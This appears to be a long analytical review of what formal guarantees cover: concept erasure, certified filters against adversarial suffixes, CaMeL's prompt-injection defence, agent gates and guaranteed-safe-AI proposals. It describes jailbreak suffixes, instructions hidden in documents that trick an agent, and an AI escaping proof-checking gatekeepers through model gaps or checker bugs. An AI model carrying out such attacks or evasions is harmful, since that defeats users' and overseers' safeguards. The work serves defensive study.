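Erased representations usually become the input to another classifier, whose predictions can reveal the erased concept. Ravfogel and colleagues studied this with log-linear models, which compute a linear score for each possible label and predict the highest-scoring one.

In the four-point example, a log-linear model could use four labels with the scores x + y, −x + y, −x − y and x − y. Each point gets its own label. For example, the point (1, 1) scores 2, 0, −2 and 0, so it gets the first label. A second model only has to learn that the first and third labels mean class A. The guarantee does not apply here because picking the highest score is not a linear operation, even though each score is linear.

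Ravfogel and colleagues then tried this on BERT's representations of the biographies, after erasing gender with RLACE, an earlier linear method. Models with four to eight labels recovered almost all of the gender information. The researchers had trained these models to leak gender. An ordinary profession classifier may leak much less, as it did in tests with pairs of professions.

They also proved that a classifier with only two labels, such as yes and no, can leak only a small amount. The proof assumes guardedness against models that can express only two levels of confidence, which equal averages don't guarantee. In the four-point example, the threshold rule has two labels, and its answer "A" is always right. Anyone relying on the two-label theorem after running LEACE would need to check this assumption first.

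Belrose and colleagues mention the leak in a footnote, noting that a classifier that takes another classifier's probabilities as input is no longer linear. Ravfogel and Cotterell worked on both papers.

### Erasing what nonlinear probes can read

Newer methods try to stop nonlinear probes as well. Obliviator, from Akbari and colleagues, measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Ordinary covariance detects only linear relationships, but HSIC also detects smooth functions of the representation that vary with smooth functions of the attribute, as the product of the coordinates does in the four-point example. With a suitable choice of functions, HSIC is zero only if the representation and the attribute are statistically independent, in which case no probe could beat a constant guess.

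Obliviator trains a small neural network to rewrite the representations to reduce their HSIC with the unwanted attribute, while keeping them informative about everything else. It then selects functions of the new representations that preserve useful information and have no measurable link to the attribute. It repeats both steps until probes perform at about chance.

Akbari and colleagues compared Obliviator with rival methods, not including LEACE, on the biographies and two collections of tweets, from which they aimed to erase race. For each result, they trained ten probes of two types and reported the most accurate. In the main comparisons, the best rival method left the attribute readable at 8 to 14 percentage points above chance, while Obliviator reduced this to chance.

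Erasure reduced task accuracy only slightly when the attribute was unrelated to the task. In one set of tweets with no link between race and sentiment, reducing the probe's accuracy on race to 55% lowered accuracy on sentiment from 75.4% to 74.5%. When the researchers selected tweets so that 80% of the happy ones and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English, erasure lowered sentiment accuracy from 72.4% to 57.8%.

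Obliviator's results show resistance to the probes that Akbari and colleagues tried, but don't prove independence. The theorem about HSIC applies to its exact value over the whole population, whereas Obliviator estimates HSIC from a sample, approximates it to save computation, and minimises it with a procedure that may not reach zero.

The paper's appendix shows that a failed probe can be misleading. In a simpler version of the method, neural probes performed at chance, which looked like complete erasure, but a different type of classifier still reached about 80%. The neural probes did about as well after the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, which showed that the information had still been there and the probes had been hard to train.

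Another method, presented in *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026), trains a neural probe to detect the concept, then moves each representation in a direction that weakens the probe's prediction. To avoid damaging other information, it moves representations only in directions in which similar, unedited representations naturally vary. It makes up to 60 rounds of small moves and retrains the probe every eight rounds.

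The full version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then removes the two directions in which the classes differ most in their spread. In the four-point example, class A is spread along one diagonal and class B along the other, so this second step would move all four points to (0, 0), erasing the class along with everything else. Removing two directions from a representation with hundreds or thousands of dimensions loses far less information.

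Avitan and colleagues tested three concepts on 13 language models: the gender of a biography's subject, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and the safety of a response. The table gives the average accuracy of a new neural probe. For MANCE++, the average is from the best round that reduced accuracy on a related task by no more than five points.

| Concept | Always guessing the commonest class | After LEACE | After MANCE++ |
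|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 53.9% |
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.0% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 51.2% |

These results are impressive, but they slightly overstate the method's performance because the researchers picked the best round using the same test scores they reported. They also measured the remaining information with only one type of probe, a small neural network, the same type that failed to find the surviving information in the simpler version of Obliviator.

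Obliviator did much worse here than in its own paper. With the same five-point limit, it reduced the gender probe to chance on none of the 13 models, while MANCE++ did so on 12. The models and settings were different, and researchers may not get the best results from a rival's method. Still, "chance accuracy" depends on the model, the settings and the probe.

Avitan and colleagues say that their figures are "empirical measurements under a fixed probe protocol rather than guarantees". A general proof may not be possible. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can feasibly block every nonlinear attacker without destroying useful information, unless they know in detail how the data were generated. A representation could in principle contain gender in encrypted form, so that every practical probe would fail but someone with the key could still read it.

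### From a theorem to a "mindwipe"

The LEACE paper mostly keeps its main qualifier, "linear". The word appears in the title's phrase "perfect linear concept erasure" and in the abstract's claim that the method "provably prevents all linear classifiers from detecting a concept". The paper also lists the restriction to linear erasure in its limitations section. The word "detecting" is still too strong, because the threshold rule is a linear classifier and it detects the class three times out of four. Only the formal definition makes clear that the guarantee concerns loss.

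An online forum post announcing LEACE opened with the question "Ever wanted to mindwipe an LLM?" The next sentence accurately described LEACE as a method that "provably erases all linearly-encoded information about a concept" from a network's activations (its internal representations). LEACE leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so anyone who can run the model without the edit gets the original representations back, whereas "mindwipe" suggests that the model itself has forgotten something.

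Specialists can also overread the theorem. An appendix to the MANCE paper says that LEACE leaves "no linear classifier above majority-class accuracy". The four-point example contradicts this, because the threshold rule is right 75% of the time, while always guessing the most common class is right half the time. The mistake is easy to make, because logistic regression did fall to chance in the tests on BERT.

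Akbari and colleagues write that Obliviator "guards unwanted attributes against nonlinear adversaries" and, in an appendix, that it "consistently achieves full concept erasure". Both claims omit the qualifier that matters most for this method, which is that erasure was tested only with the probes they tried. It would have been accurate, and still a strong claim, to say that Obliviator reduced all of those probes to chance accuracy.

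### Whether networks store concepts linearly

Defenders of linear erasure can argue that the nonlinear information left behind doesn't matter much. Belrose and colleagues cite interpretability research that describes networks as storing features along linear directions. If a network uses a concept only through these directions, removing the linear information stops the network from using the concept, even if a nonlinear probe could still find traces of it.

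Their main evidence comes from concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer in turn. They scrubbed parts of speech from seven language models and measured how well each could still predict text, in bits per byte (lower is better). Scrubbing raised LLaMA 7B's score from 0.69 to 1.73, while removing the same number of random dimensions left it at 0.69. The model therefore relied heavily on the linear information about parts of speech, or on something closely tied to it.

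This doesn't show that the model lacked nonlinear information about parts of speech or didn't use it. The erasure may also have damaged more than the intended concept. The loss for Pythia 12B, another of the models, rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 for a predictor that uses only how common each token is. A model that had lost only information about parts of speech should still have done better than that predictor.

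The probe results are evidence against the strongest form of the defence. After LEACE, a small neural network could identify gender 74.3% of the time on average, and 88.9% on one of the Llama models. Substantial nonlinear information about gender therefore survives LEACE in ordinary language models.

Probes can't show whether a model uses the information they find, and the model may hardly use it. In BERT, probes detect parts of speech best in the earlier layers, but erasing part-of-speech information from a single layer did the most harm at layer 11, near the end.

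The defence is most convincing when the rest of the system is fixed and simple, such as a linear scoring rule that nobody will retrain. It is much weaker if someone can train a new classifier on the edited representations, since even refitting a linear one brought back much of the gender gap. It would also be weaker if developers built the edit into training. Belrose and colleagues suggest doing this next, but don't know whether the network would learn to encode the concept in a nonlinear form that the edit can't remove.

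## Certificates for language models, agents and whole AI systems

An AI product usually has many components, and a proof may cover only one of them. A chatbot, for example, may combine a language model with a filter that blocks harmful requests. An agent is a language model that can act through tools, such as programs that send email or make payments. Nobody knows how to prove that a large language model will always behave safely, so researchers have mostly proved things about the simpler components around it. The usefulness of such a proof to a user depends on the rest of the product.

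### A filter that withstands added text

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but attackers can often get around this training by adding text to the request. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) cites an attack in which adding 20 tokens of apparent gibberish could reduce the accuracy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on harmful prompts to 16%, and proposes a defence called erase-and-check.

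Erase-and-check needs a safety filter, a program that labels a prompt harmful or safe. In its simplest form, the defence runs the filter on the whole prompt, then removes tokens one at a time from the end, running the filter after each removal, until it has removed d tokens. It blocks the prompt if the filter labels any of these versions harmful.

Suppose d is 20 and an attacker adds five tokens to the end of a harmful prompt. After five removals, the filter sees exactly the original prompt. If it flags that prompt, erase-and-check must block the attacker's version too, whatever the five tokens were. Over any set of harmful prompts, therefore,

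share blocked with up to d added tokens ≥ share the filter flags with none added.

Kumar and colleagues could therefore certify their defence without running any attacks. They only had to test the filter on plain harmful prompts from AdvBench, a public collection. The certified accuracy was 92% on 520 prompts with Llama 2, a Meta language model, as the filter, and 100% on 120 prompts with DistilBERT, a small classifier that they trained for the task.

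Erase-and-check improves on the DistilBERT filter alone, which detected none of the harmful prompts under an attack that added only 12 tokens. With erase-and-check, no suffix of up to 20 tokens can make the filter miss a prompt that it would otherwise have flagged.

But no theorem covers the filter's accuracy on plain prompts, so any mistake it makes there carries over to the certificate. If Llama 2 classifies a harmful request as safe, the attacker may not need to add anything to it. Kumar and colleagues warn that the Llama 2 version is "ineffective the remaining 8% of the time". This slightly overstates the problem, because the filter may still flag a shortened version of a prompt that it missed, although the theorem gives no guarantee for those prompts.

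DistilBERT's perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks. With no misses in 120 prompts, the true miss rate on similar prompts could still be as high as 2.5%, at 95% confidence. Kumar and colleagues used the other 400 AdvBench prompts to train and validate the classifier, so the test is poor evidence of how it handles requests written in a different style.

A filter that flags everything would have a certified accuracy of 100% at every length, just as an image classifier that always gives the same answer has an infinite certified radius. Kumar and colleagues therefore also tested safe prompts. With up to 20 removals, the defence passed 97% of them with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. Longer attacks require more checks, and each check can raise a false alarm.

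The number of checks can also become impractically large. If the attacker may scatter tokens throughout the prompt, the program has to check the prompt with every possible set of up to d tokens removed. A 100-token prompt has about 167,000 such versions when d is 3 and more than 10²⁰ when d is 20. In tests of this scattered-token check, DistilBERT took 28 seconds per prompt with d set to 6.

The threat model assumes that the longer prompt contains the original harmful prompt unchanged, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request or spreads it over several innocent-looking messages. It also doesn't cover the language model behind the filter, and the certificate would stay the same if a company replaced that model with a far more dangerous one.

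The paper's abstract carefully limits the guarantee to attacks "up to a certain size". Its conclusion describes a framework to "certify the safety of large language models", but the theorem covers only the filter's labels, not the whole model.

### Limiting what untrusted text can do

Filtering the user's prompt doesn't protect an agent from instructions in the material it reads. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in an email or web page for the agent to follow. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues designed CaMeL (*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025) to limit the consequences if the language model is fooled.

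Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. One language model sees only this request and writes a short program to find the meeting notes, extract Bob's address and the document's name, and send the email. A second model reads the notes and extracts those details, but can't use any tools. An instruction hidden in the notes therefore can't add a step to the program.

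It could still trick the second model into extracting the attacker's address. CaMeL therefore records where each piece of data came from and who may see it. Before the agent uses a tool, ordinary code checks these records against a security policy. The policy might allow the agent to send a document only to people who already have access to it.

CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, with provable security, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. The first version of the paper gave CaMeL's figure as 67%. The security depends on the policies CaMeL enforces. If a policy let the agent email any document to anyone, the documents would be no safer with CaMeL than without it.

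Debenedetti and colleagues exclude attacks that affect only the text the user reads. Hidden instructions could make the agent summarise an email incorrectly, or tell the user to click on a malicious link, without changing which tools the agent uses or where data goes. A user who acts on the false summary could still be harmed. Even so, preventing a stranger's email from adding a payment to the agent's plan seems worth a loss of seven percentage points.

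### Two certificates that don't combine

A whole system can be unsafe even if every component has a valid certificate. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) proves this for agents that act on records returned by tools.

In one example, an agent proposes to approve a transaction. Its record shows a risk score of 0.46 from a credit check, and the policy allows scores of up to 0.60 from that source. But the record may be wrong in two ways. It is slightly out of date, so the true score could be up to 0.10 higher. It may also name the wrong source, and if the score came from a sanctions screen, the limit is only 0.52.

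| Possible error | Highest true score | Limit | Safe to approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Score only | 0.56 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Source only | 0.46 | 0.52 | Yes |
| Score and source | 0.56 | 0.52 | No |

One certificate could be correct that no allowed error in the score alone makes the approval unsafe, and another could be correct about the same claim for the source. Together they don't rule out an unsafe approval when both errors occur at once. With these limits, that can happen for every score above 0.42 and up to 0.50.

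CAGE, the gate that Delattre and colleagues designed, checks the whole range of possible scores for each plausible source and sends the decision to a person if any combination is unsafe. In tests based on French income limits for social housing, which vary by area, a gate that checked only the record it received approved all 1,773 cases with this problem. The exact version of CAGE approved none. Delattre and colleagues don't know how often such cases arise in deployed agents.

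Sequences of actions can fail in a similar way. An agent might have permission to read a confidential file and to post on a public website. Each action is acceptable alone, but the agent could publish the file by doing one after the other. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, highlights one in which blocking most individually unsafe actions didn't reliably lead to safe completion of the task. Two recent benchmarks show a similar pattern.

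### Certifying the policy or only an imitation of it

Delattre and colleagues label each result according to what the proof covers. If an organisation has written its policy as suitable executable rules, CAGE can check those rules directly, and the result is "policy-certified".

Some policies exist only as examples, such as a list of past transactions that turned out to be fraudulent. For these, CAGE uses a neural network trained to imitate the policy, and the result is only "gate-certified". The proof shows that small errors in the record won't turn the network's approval into a refusal, but not that the network agrees with the policy. Delattre and colleagues measure that agreement separately.

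The difference can be large. In one test on card transactions with written rules, the exact version made no unsafe approvals, but 8.2% of a learned gate's certified approvals were unsafe under the rules once possible errors were taken into account. Another test measured how well gates stopped real fraud, for which no written rule existed. Under attack, the same type of certified gate let through 41% of the fraud, only slightly less than the 48% for a comparable gate without a certificate. A gate based on randomized smoothing let through 4.4%, but certified only 40% of the legitimate transactions, compared with 72% for the other certified gate.

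These failures are consistent with the certificates. A bank that knew only that its gate was "certified" might expect it to catch most fraud. The label "gate-certified" would at least prompt someone to ask how well the gate matches the policy.

Policy-certified results have conditions too. In one set of tests, scores drifted beyond the allowed 0.10 once records were about ten seconds old. The certificate also covers one decision at a time. Delattre and colleagues say it does not cover the agent's choice of tools, its resistance to prompt injection or anything that takes several steps. They found that CaMeL and CAGE each blocked a case that the other allowed, so an agent could benefit from using both.

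### Proposals for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs about what an entire AI system does in the world. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that such proofs are the only way to guarantee control of AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work. "No matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible," they write. They propose that secure hardware should run a program or carry out an action only if it comes with a proof of safety. A simple program would check the AI's proof, so the AI would not have to be trusted, however clever it was.

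A proof can only show that something is impossible in a mathematical model, so it applies to the real machine only if the model describes that machine correctly. An AI could look for differences between the two, or for faults in the proof checker, like the bugs that let Lean accept false theorems.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a broader family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that the AI meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

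For a warehouse robot, the world model might include the robot's stopping distance and the speed at which people walk. The specification might require the chance of hitting someone to stay below one in a million per hour. The verifier would have to show that the robot's controller keeps the risk below this limit in every situation the model allows. If the model left out spilled oil, which lengthens the stopping distance, the proof would still be valid, but the robot might hit someone.

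Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and give a simple formula for it. Suppose a proof shows that a system is safe in the model for n steps, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The probability that the real system stays safe is then at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001, this is 99% for ten steps but only 37% for a thousand. The real system may be much safer, since many errors in a model are harmless, but the proof can't establish that.

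The definition of "guaranteed safe" is also looser than someone who read only the phrase "guaranteed safe AI" would probably expect. Besides a formal proof, it allows a proved limit on the probability of harm, or even an estimate of that limit that becomes accurate with more computation.

### Objections about the physical world

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by one of the paper's co-authors, describes the critiques by Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the two most substantive. Both value formal verification but think its advocates promise too much.

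Dickson mainly objects that proofs apply to symbols, and nobody has an accurate symbolic model of most of the things that matter for AI safety. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers had verified that its software was free of certain internal errors, but no proof covered the landing. About half of all Mars missions had failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that put software at roughly a fifth of the risk, so even perfect software would have left most of the risk in place.

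Biology is harder to model than a landing. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, which was close to the limit of what anyone could do. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and predicting the effects of a new virus could mean simulating years of the body's life.

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing tool, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model doesn't solve the safety problem: "you've just moved it around a bit." Someone still has to show that the model matches reality, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort studying the threats directly.

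Hatfield-Dodds also says that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. This claim is too strong if it covers every property. Hu and colleagues certified image classifiers with more than a billion parameters, but only for robustness to small changes in a picture, which is much easier to define than safe behaviour by a chatbot.

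Both critics single out an example from Tegmark and Omohundro, who want DNA synthesis machines to require a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that such a proof would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since nobody understands what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

### Replies to the critics

Omohundro has replied that the proposal never required a computer to work out which DNA is safe. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would have to prove only that it was making one of them. Engineers could plausibly verify such a machine, and it would prevent a rogue AI from ordering an unlisted virus. But the safety of the listed sequences would depend on the board's judgement, not on a theorem. The critics were responding to the original paper's stronger promise that AI would not synthesise biochemical designs unless they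 were "provably safe for humans".

The reply reflects a more general argument that engineers can design systems so that the important properties are easy to prove, instead of verifying systems as they find them. Tegmark and Omohundro agree with Hatfield-Dodds that the workings of language models look too messy for such proofs. They expect neural networks to help discover algorithms and proofs, while most of the powerful software people run would be ordinary code that a checker can verify.

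Dickson had also described the advocates as hoping for failure rates of effectively zero. Martinez Suñe points out that Dalrymple and colleagues don't rely on such rates, because a specification can allow a small, stated probability of harm. Dickson's description better fits Tegmark and Omohundro, who write about AI that "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons".

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They say a model can include its own uncertainty and doesn't have to predict exactly what people will do. It can list everything a person might plausibly do, and the system must then be safe in each case. This makes a guarantee more trustworthy but harder to obtain. A warehouse robot that had to be safe for every possible human movement might have to stay still whenever someone was nearby.

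They also argue that if an AI can plan well enough to threaten humanity, people should be able to build a sufficiently accurate model of the world. This is less convincing, because a dangerous AI needs only one plan that works and can correct mistakes along the way, whereas a proof of safety has to cover every plan the AI might try.

Their best argument is that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and in a world model they are at least written down. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) similarly argues that, in formal methods generally, a proof is meaningful as evidence because of its limits. An engineer can test a written assumption about a robot's stopping distance. The advantage disappears if the people who rely on the proof never see the assumptions.

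### What AI-written proofs have changed

In 2023, the work required to produce proofs was a serious obstacle. Tegmark and Omohundro noted that year that verifying even a small operating system had taken "gargantuan effort" and predicted that AI would soon do such work quickly. AI can now help verify both mathematics and practical systems.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person used AI agents to build and verify a complete system, from the application down to the chip design, in five weeks. The author paid only for consumer AI subscriptions, but is a specialist in formal methods and doesn't claim that others could do the same. The paper states exactly how thoroughly each layer was verified, which matters because a phrase such as "verified from application to silicon" could hide a weakly verified layer.

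AI has helped less with deciding what to prove. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* finds that programs for translating ordinary language into formal specifications usually produce valid syntax but often get the meaning wrong. A verifier could then prove that an agent obeys a rule that nobody intended. The survey warns that this could create false assurance, and finds that no current approach meets all of its criteria, which include sound proofs, scalability and useful agents.

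Descriptions of verification can still be too broad. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says that verification guarantees that AI systems and the infrastructure around them "behave exactly as intended", but a proof shows only that a system meets its written specification. A few lines later, the agenda says more accurately that verification can't eliminate all risks but can secure many vulnerable components.

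### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded the most direct attempt to put these ideas into practice, the £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme, which runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. Dalrymple was its first director. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could control physical systems, such as an electricity grid, under mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checked its proofs.

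The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose AI had improved faster than expected, so it no longer made sense to pay a team to train specialised models. ARIA moved £18 million from that work to tools for modelling and verification. It later cancelled a planned funding round for physical applications and made cybersecurity the priority.

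In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan she published as the new director in May 2026, Nora Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims mainly to make society more resilient by verifying critical software and hardware. This change moves it towards the kind of system the critics agree formal methods can handle, but doesn't prove them right, because ARIA still hopes to verify physical systems as its tools improve.

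There is good evidence that verification works for such systems. Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier US military research programme in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, even on a helicopter that could carry a crew. Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall as an early goal for ARIA, to protect power grids and water systems that now send their control signals over the internet. The firewall could stop an AI from breaking into a power station through that connection, but it wouldn't make the AI safe.

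As AI writes more of the proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend more on the specifications and assumptions, so part of the programme develops ways for people to check them. ARIA's 2026 call for cybersecurity projects also invited teams to attack the verified components.

Ammann also points out, as Dickson had, that someone who receives a proof needs a good reason to believe it is about the system in front of them. A customer can check every line of a proof about a chip or an online chatbot and still not know whether the supplier is running the version the proof describes.

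## How readers understand guarantees and where qualifiers are lost

Most people who rely on a guarantee read a sentence about it on a product page or in the news, or ask a chatbot, instead of reading the theorem. Experiments on how people interpret such sentences have mainly covered differential privacy. Most of the evidence on how qualifiers are lost between a paper and its readers comes from medicine and psychology.

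### What people expect from differential privacy

Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *I need a better description*, collected 76 published descriptions of differential privacy from companies, news outlets and academic work. They sorted the descriptions into six themes and tested one sentence for each. One sentence called differential privacy the "gold standard" in data privacy, another mentioned that companies like Apple and Uber use it, and a third said that people "incur almost no risk" by joining the dataset.

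Researchers asked 1,208 American online workers to imagine sharing either their salary with a pay transparency campaign or their medical records with a research non-profit. Some people read one of six sentences about privacy protection, while a comparison group read none. Everyone then judged whether hackers, the police and others could learn their information.

The right answers depend on who adds the noise. In the local version that Apple uses, people's own devices add it, so a hacker who breaks into the company's database finds only noisy records. In the central version, the organisation collects exact data and adds noise only to the statistics it publishes, so a hacker, or a police officer with a court order, could obtain the exact records. Most of the 76 descriptions didn't indicate which version they covered.

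The "almost no risk" sentence multiplied by 2.58 the odds that people thought their data was safe from hackers, and by 1.86 the odds that they thought it was safe from the police. The "gold standard" sentence multiplied the odds of believing the data was safe from hackers by 1.94, though it doesn't explain how the method works. In a typical central system, these beliefs are false. This is a part-to-whole gap, because the theorem covers the published statistics but not the database behind them.

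Cummings and colleagues made 36 comparisons of this kind and didn't correct for the number of tests. Half were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about two, so the overall pattern is convincing even if some of the weaker results are flukes.

People were right about roughly half of the possible disclosures in a central system and fewer than half in a local one, where they tended to underestimate the protection. The same vague sentence can therefore make some readers too confident and others not confident enough.

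Before agreeing to share their data, 60% of the 1,216 people in a separate survey wanted to know whether other organisations could see it, and 52% wanted to know about hackers. Only 41% wanted to know about published charts, the one risk that both versions of differential privacy address. This mismatch may explain why none of the six sentences made people significantly more willing to share their data.

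### Explaining ε

None of those sentences mentions the privacy budget. *What Are the Chances?* (Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues, 2023) tested three ways of explaining this budget on 963 Americans. Each participant imagined their employer asking staff whether they felt supported by their manager. The participant wanted to answer no, but the manager might retaliate and knew that everyone else would answer yes. The company would add noise to the number of "no" answers before showing it to the manager.

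The true number is 1 if the employee answers no, and 0 otherwise. The manager's best strategy is to suspect the employee whenever the noisy number is above 0.5. With the usual kind of noise, a manager who does this correctly identifies a "no" with probability

1 − ½e^(−ε/2),

and wrongly suspects an employee who didn't answer no with probability ½e^(−ε/2). The table gives both as the number of possible reports, out of 100, that would make the manager suspicious.

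| ε | If the employee doesn't answer no | If the employee answers no |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 61 |
| 2 | 18 | 82 |
| 4 | 7 | 93 |

One group read the two numbers for a particular ε in words. A second group also saw them as a grid of icons, and a third saw ten sample reports instead, five for each choice. One comparison group had no privacy protection, and the other read an earlier description of differential privacy that left out ε.

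The survey tested comprehension by asking people whether answering no would make the manager more likely to suspect them, and whether it would make the manager more than twice as likely to suspect them. The odds of a better score were 4.7 times as high for people who saw the numbers in words, and 7.6 times as high for people who saw the icons, as for people who saw the sample reports. People who saw the sample reports also did worse than those who had no privacy protection to understand.

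The sample reports were nevertheless the most persuasive. They nearly quadrupled the odds that people would share data, compared with the description that left out ε, while the two clearer explanations roughly doubled those odds. A company that picked the explanation that persuaded the most people to share would therefore pick the one people understood worst.

People were more likely to share when the protection was stronger. Each increase of 1 in ε, which means weaker protection, multiplied the odds of sharing by 0.81, so the odds at ε = 4 were less than half of those at ε = 0.1.

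Leaving out ε didn't seem to gain people's trust. The explanation in words roughly doubled the odds of sharing compared with either comparison group, which suggests that a description without ε was no more persuasive than no protection. This agrees with Cummings and colleagues' earlier finding. But a study by Xiong and colleagues, discussed in both papers, found that promises of differential privacy did make people more willing to share sensitive information. That study used longer descriptions and excluded people who twice failed to understand them, so the question is still open.

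Even the clearest explanation simplifies the guarantee. At ε = 2, the manager guesses correctly from 82 of every 100 reports, but some reports are more revealing and could make an initially undecided manager 88% sure. At ε = 4, the figures are 93 of every 100 and 98%.

The experiment also concerned a much simpler guarantee than those for trained models, with one yes-or-no answer, one published number and a manager whose prior knowledge was given in the scenario. Someone whose posts fill forty of VaultGemma's training sequences would need a different table, and would first have to find out how many sequences their posts fill. The participants were younger and better educated than Americans in general, and their decision was hypothetical.

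### How broadly people read a general claim

Researchers often state findings as generics, which are claims about a whole category with no stated limit, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". "Certified classifiers resist adversarial examples" is also a generic. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people to rate how widely 18 findings from psychology and medicine applied, on a five-point scale from only the people studied to everyone. Each finding appeared as a generic, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests".

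Psychologists rated the generics 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points lower. The chatbots ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, given the same task, rated them 0.25 and 0.53 points higher than laypeople did. The differences are modest, but they suggest that a specialist can write a general sentence with certain limits in mind and wrongly expect readers to infer those limits.

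According to *Generics in science communication*, people found the past-tense versions slightly more credible than the generics, and the hedged versions less credible. Mathematical guarantees need a different kind of qualifier from either. "Might" expresses doubt, but an exactly computed certificate certainly holds for every alteration smaller than its radius. A description of that theorem needs to state the radius and the norm, and adding "might" would make it less accurate. The past-tense result gives some hope that stating a limit doesn't reduce credibility, but the gain was only 0.05 points and the participants didn't rate any theorems.

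### From the paper to the news

Qualifiers can disappear in a paper's own abstract, before any journalist is involved. *Frontier Lag* (2026) examined abstracts of papers that evaluate AI models and estimated that 52.5% of them draw a conclusion about "AI" in general from tests of particular models. It gives the hypothetical headline "AI fails at clinical diagnosis" for a study that tested only GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with reasoning turned off and no access to tools or the web.

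Those papers report tests, so the estimate doesn't show how often abstracts overstate a theorem. Some abstracts on formal guarantees, such as those for LEACE and erase-and-check, include the main qualifiers.

Someone who reads only a paper's abstract may become too confident in its findings. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that a language model usually judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section, though only in some fields. The study used one model and a few journals from a single publisher.

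*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies of press releases, news and social media suggest around 30% of scientific findings become inflated on their way to the public. The figure is for science in general, not AI guarantees, and doesn't show whether researchers, press officers or reporters were responsible. Google had published the conditions on VaultGemma's guarantee, but several news outlets left them out.

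### Chatbot summaries

More readers now get summaries of research from chatbots. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as general if it was a generic statement, used the present tense or recommended an action.

According to one abstract, a weekly dose of dulaglutide, at one of two strengths, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on body mass index. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B generated a description of dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients, leaving out the dose, the comparison and the time limit. Leaving ε and the privacy unit out of a description of VaultGemma would be the same kind of omission.

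The table covers 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already had a general conclusion. For each model, it shows how many more summaries than abstracts had one. The first four models are older, and the researchers tested the other six in March 2025.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also said to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 36 |
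| Llama 2 70B | 31 | not tested |
| Claude 2 | −1 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | not tested |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models overgeneralise more. Peters and Chin-Yee also conclude that newer models tended to overgeneralise more than older ones, but the results from plain requests support this only weakly, since only two of the six newer models did worse than GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2. They report that the Claude models' summaries didn't differ significantly from the original abstracts, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 general conclusions where the originals had 20, and a sample of 100 may be too small to show whether this difference is real.

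They also compared chatbot summaries of full medical articles, written by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, with human-written summaries of the same articles in a journal for doctors. The chatbot summaries had almost five times the odds of containing a general conclusion. The human writers were experts writing for other experts, so the result doesn't show that chatbots are worse than press officers or reporters.

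These rates don't transfer directly to formal guarantees. This study counts changing "reduced" to "reduces" as overgeneralising, and such changes were common, but the present tense is correct for a theorem. The loss of doses and time limits is more relevant, because these details restrict a finding much as a radius or a privacy unit restricts a guarantee.

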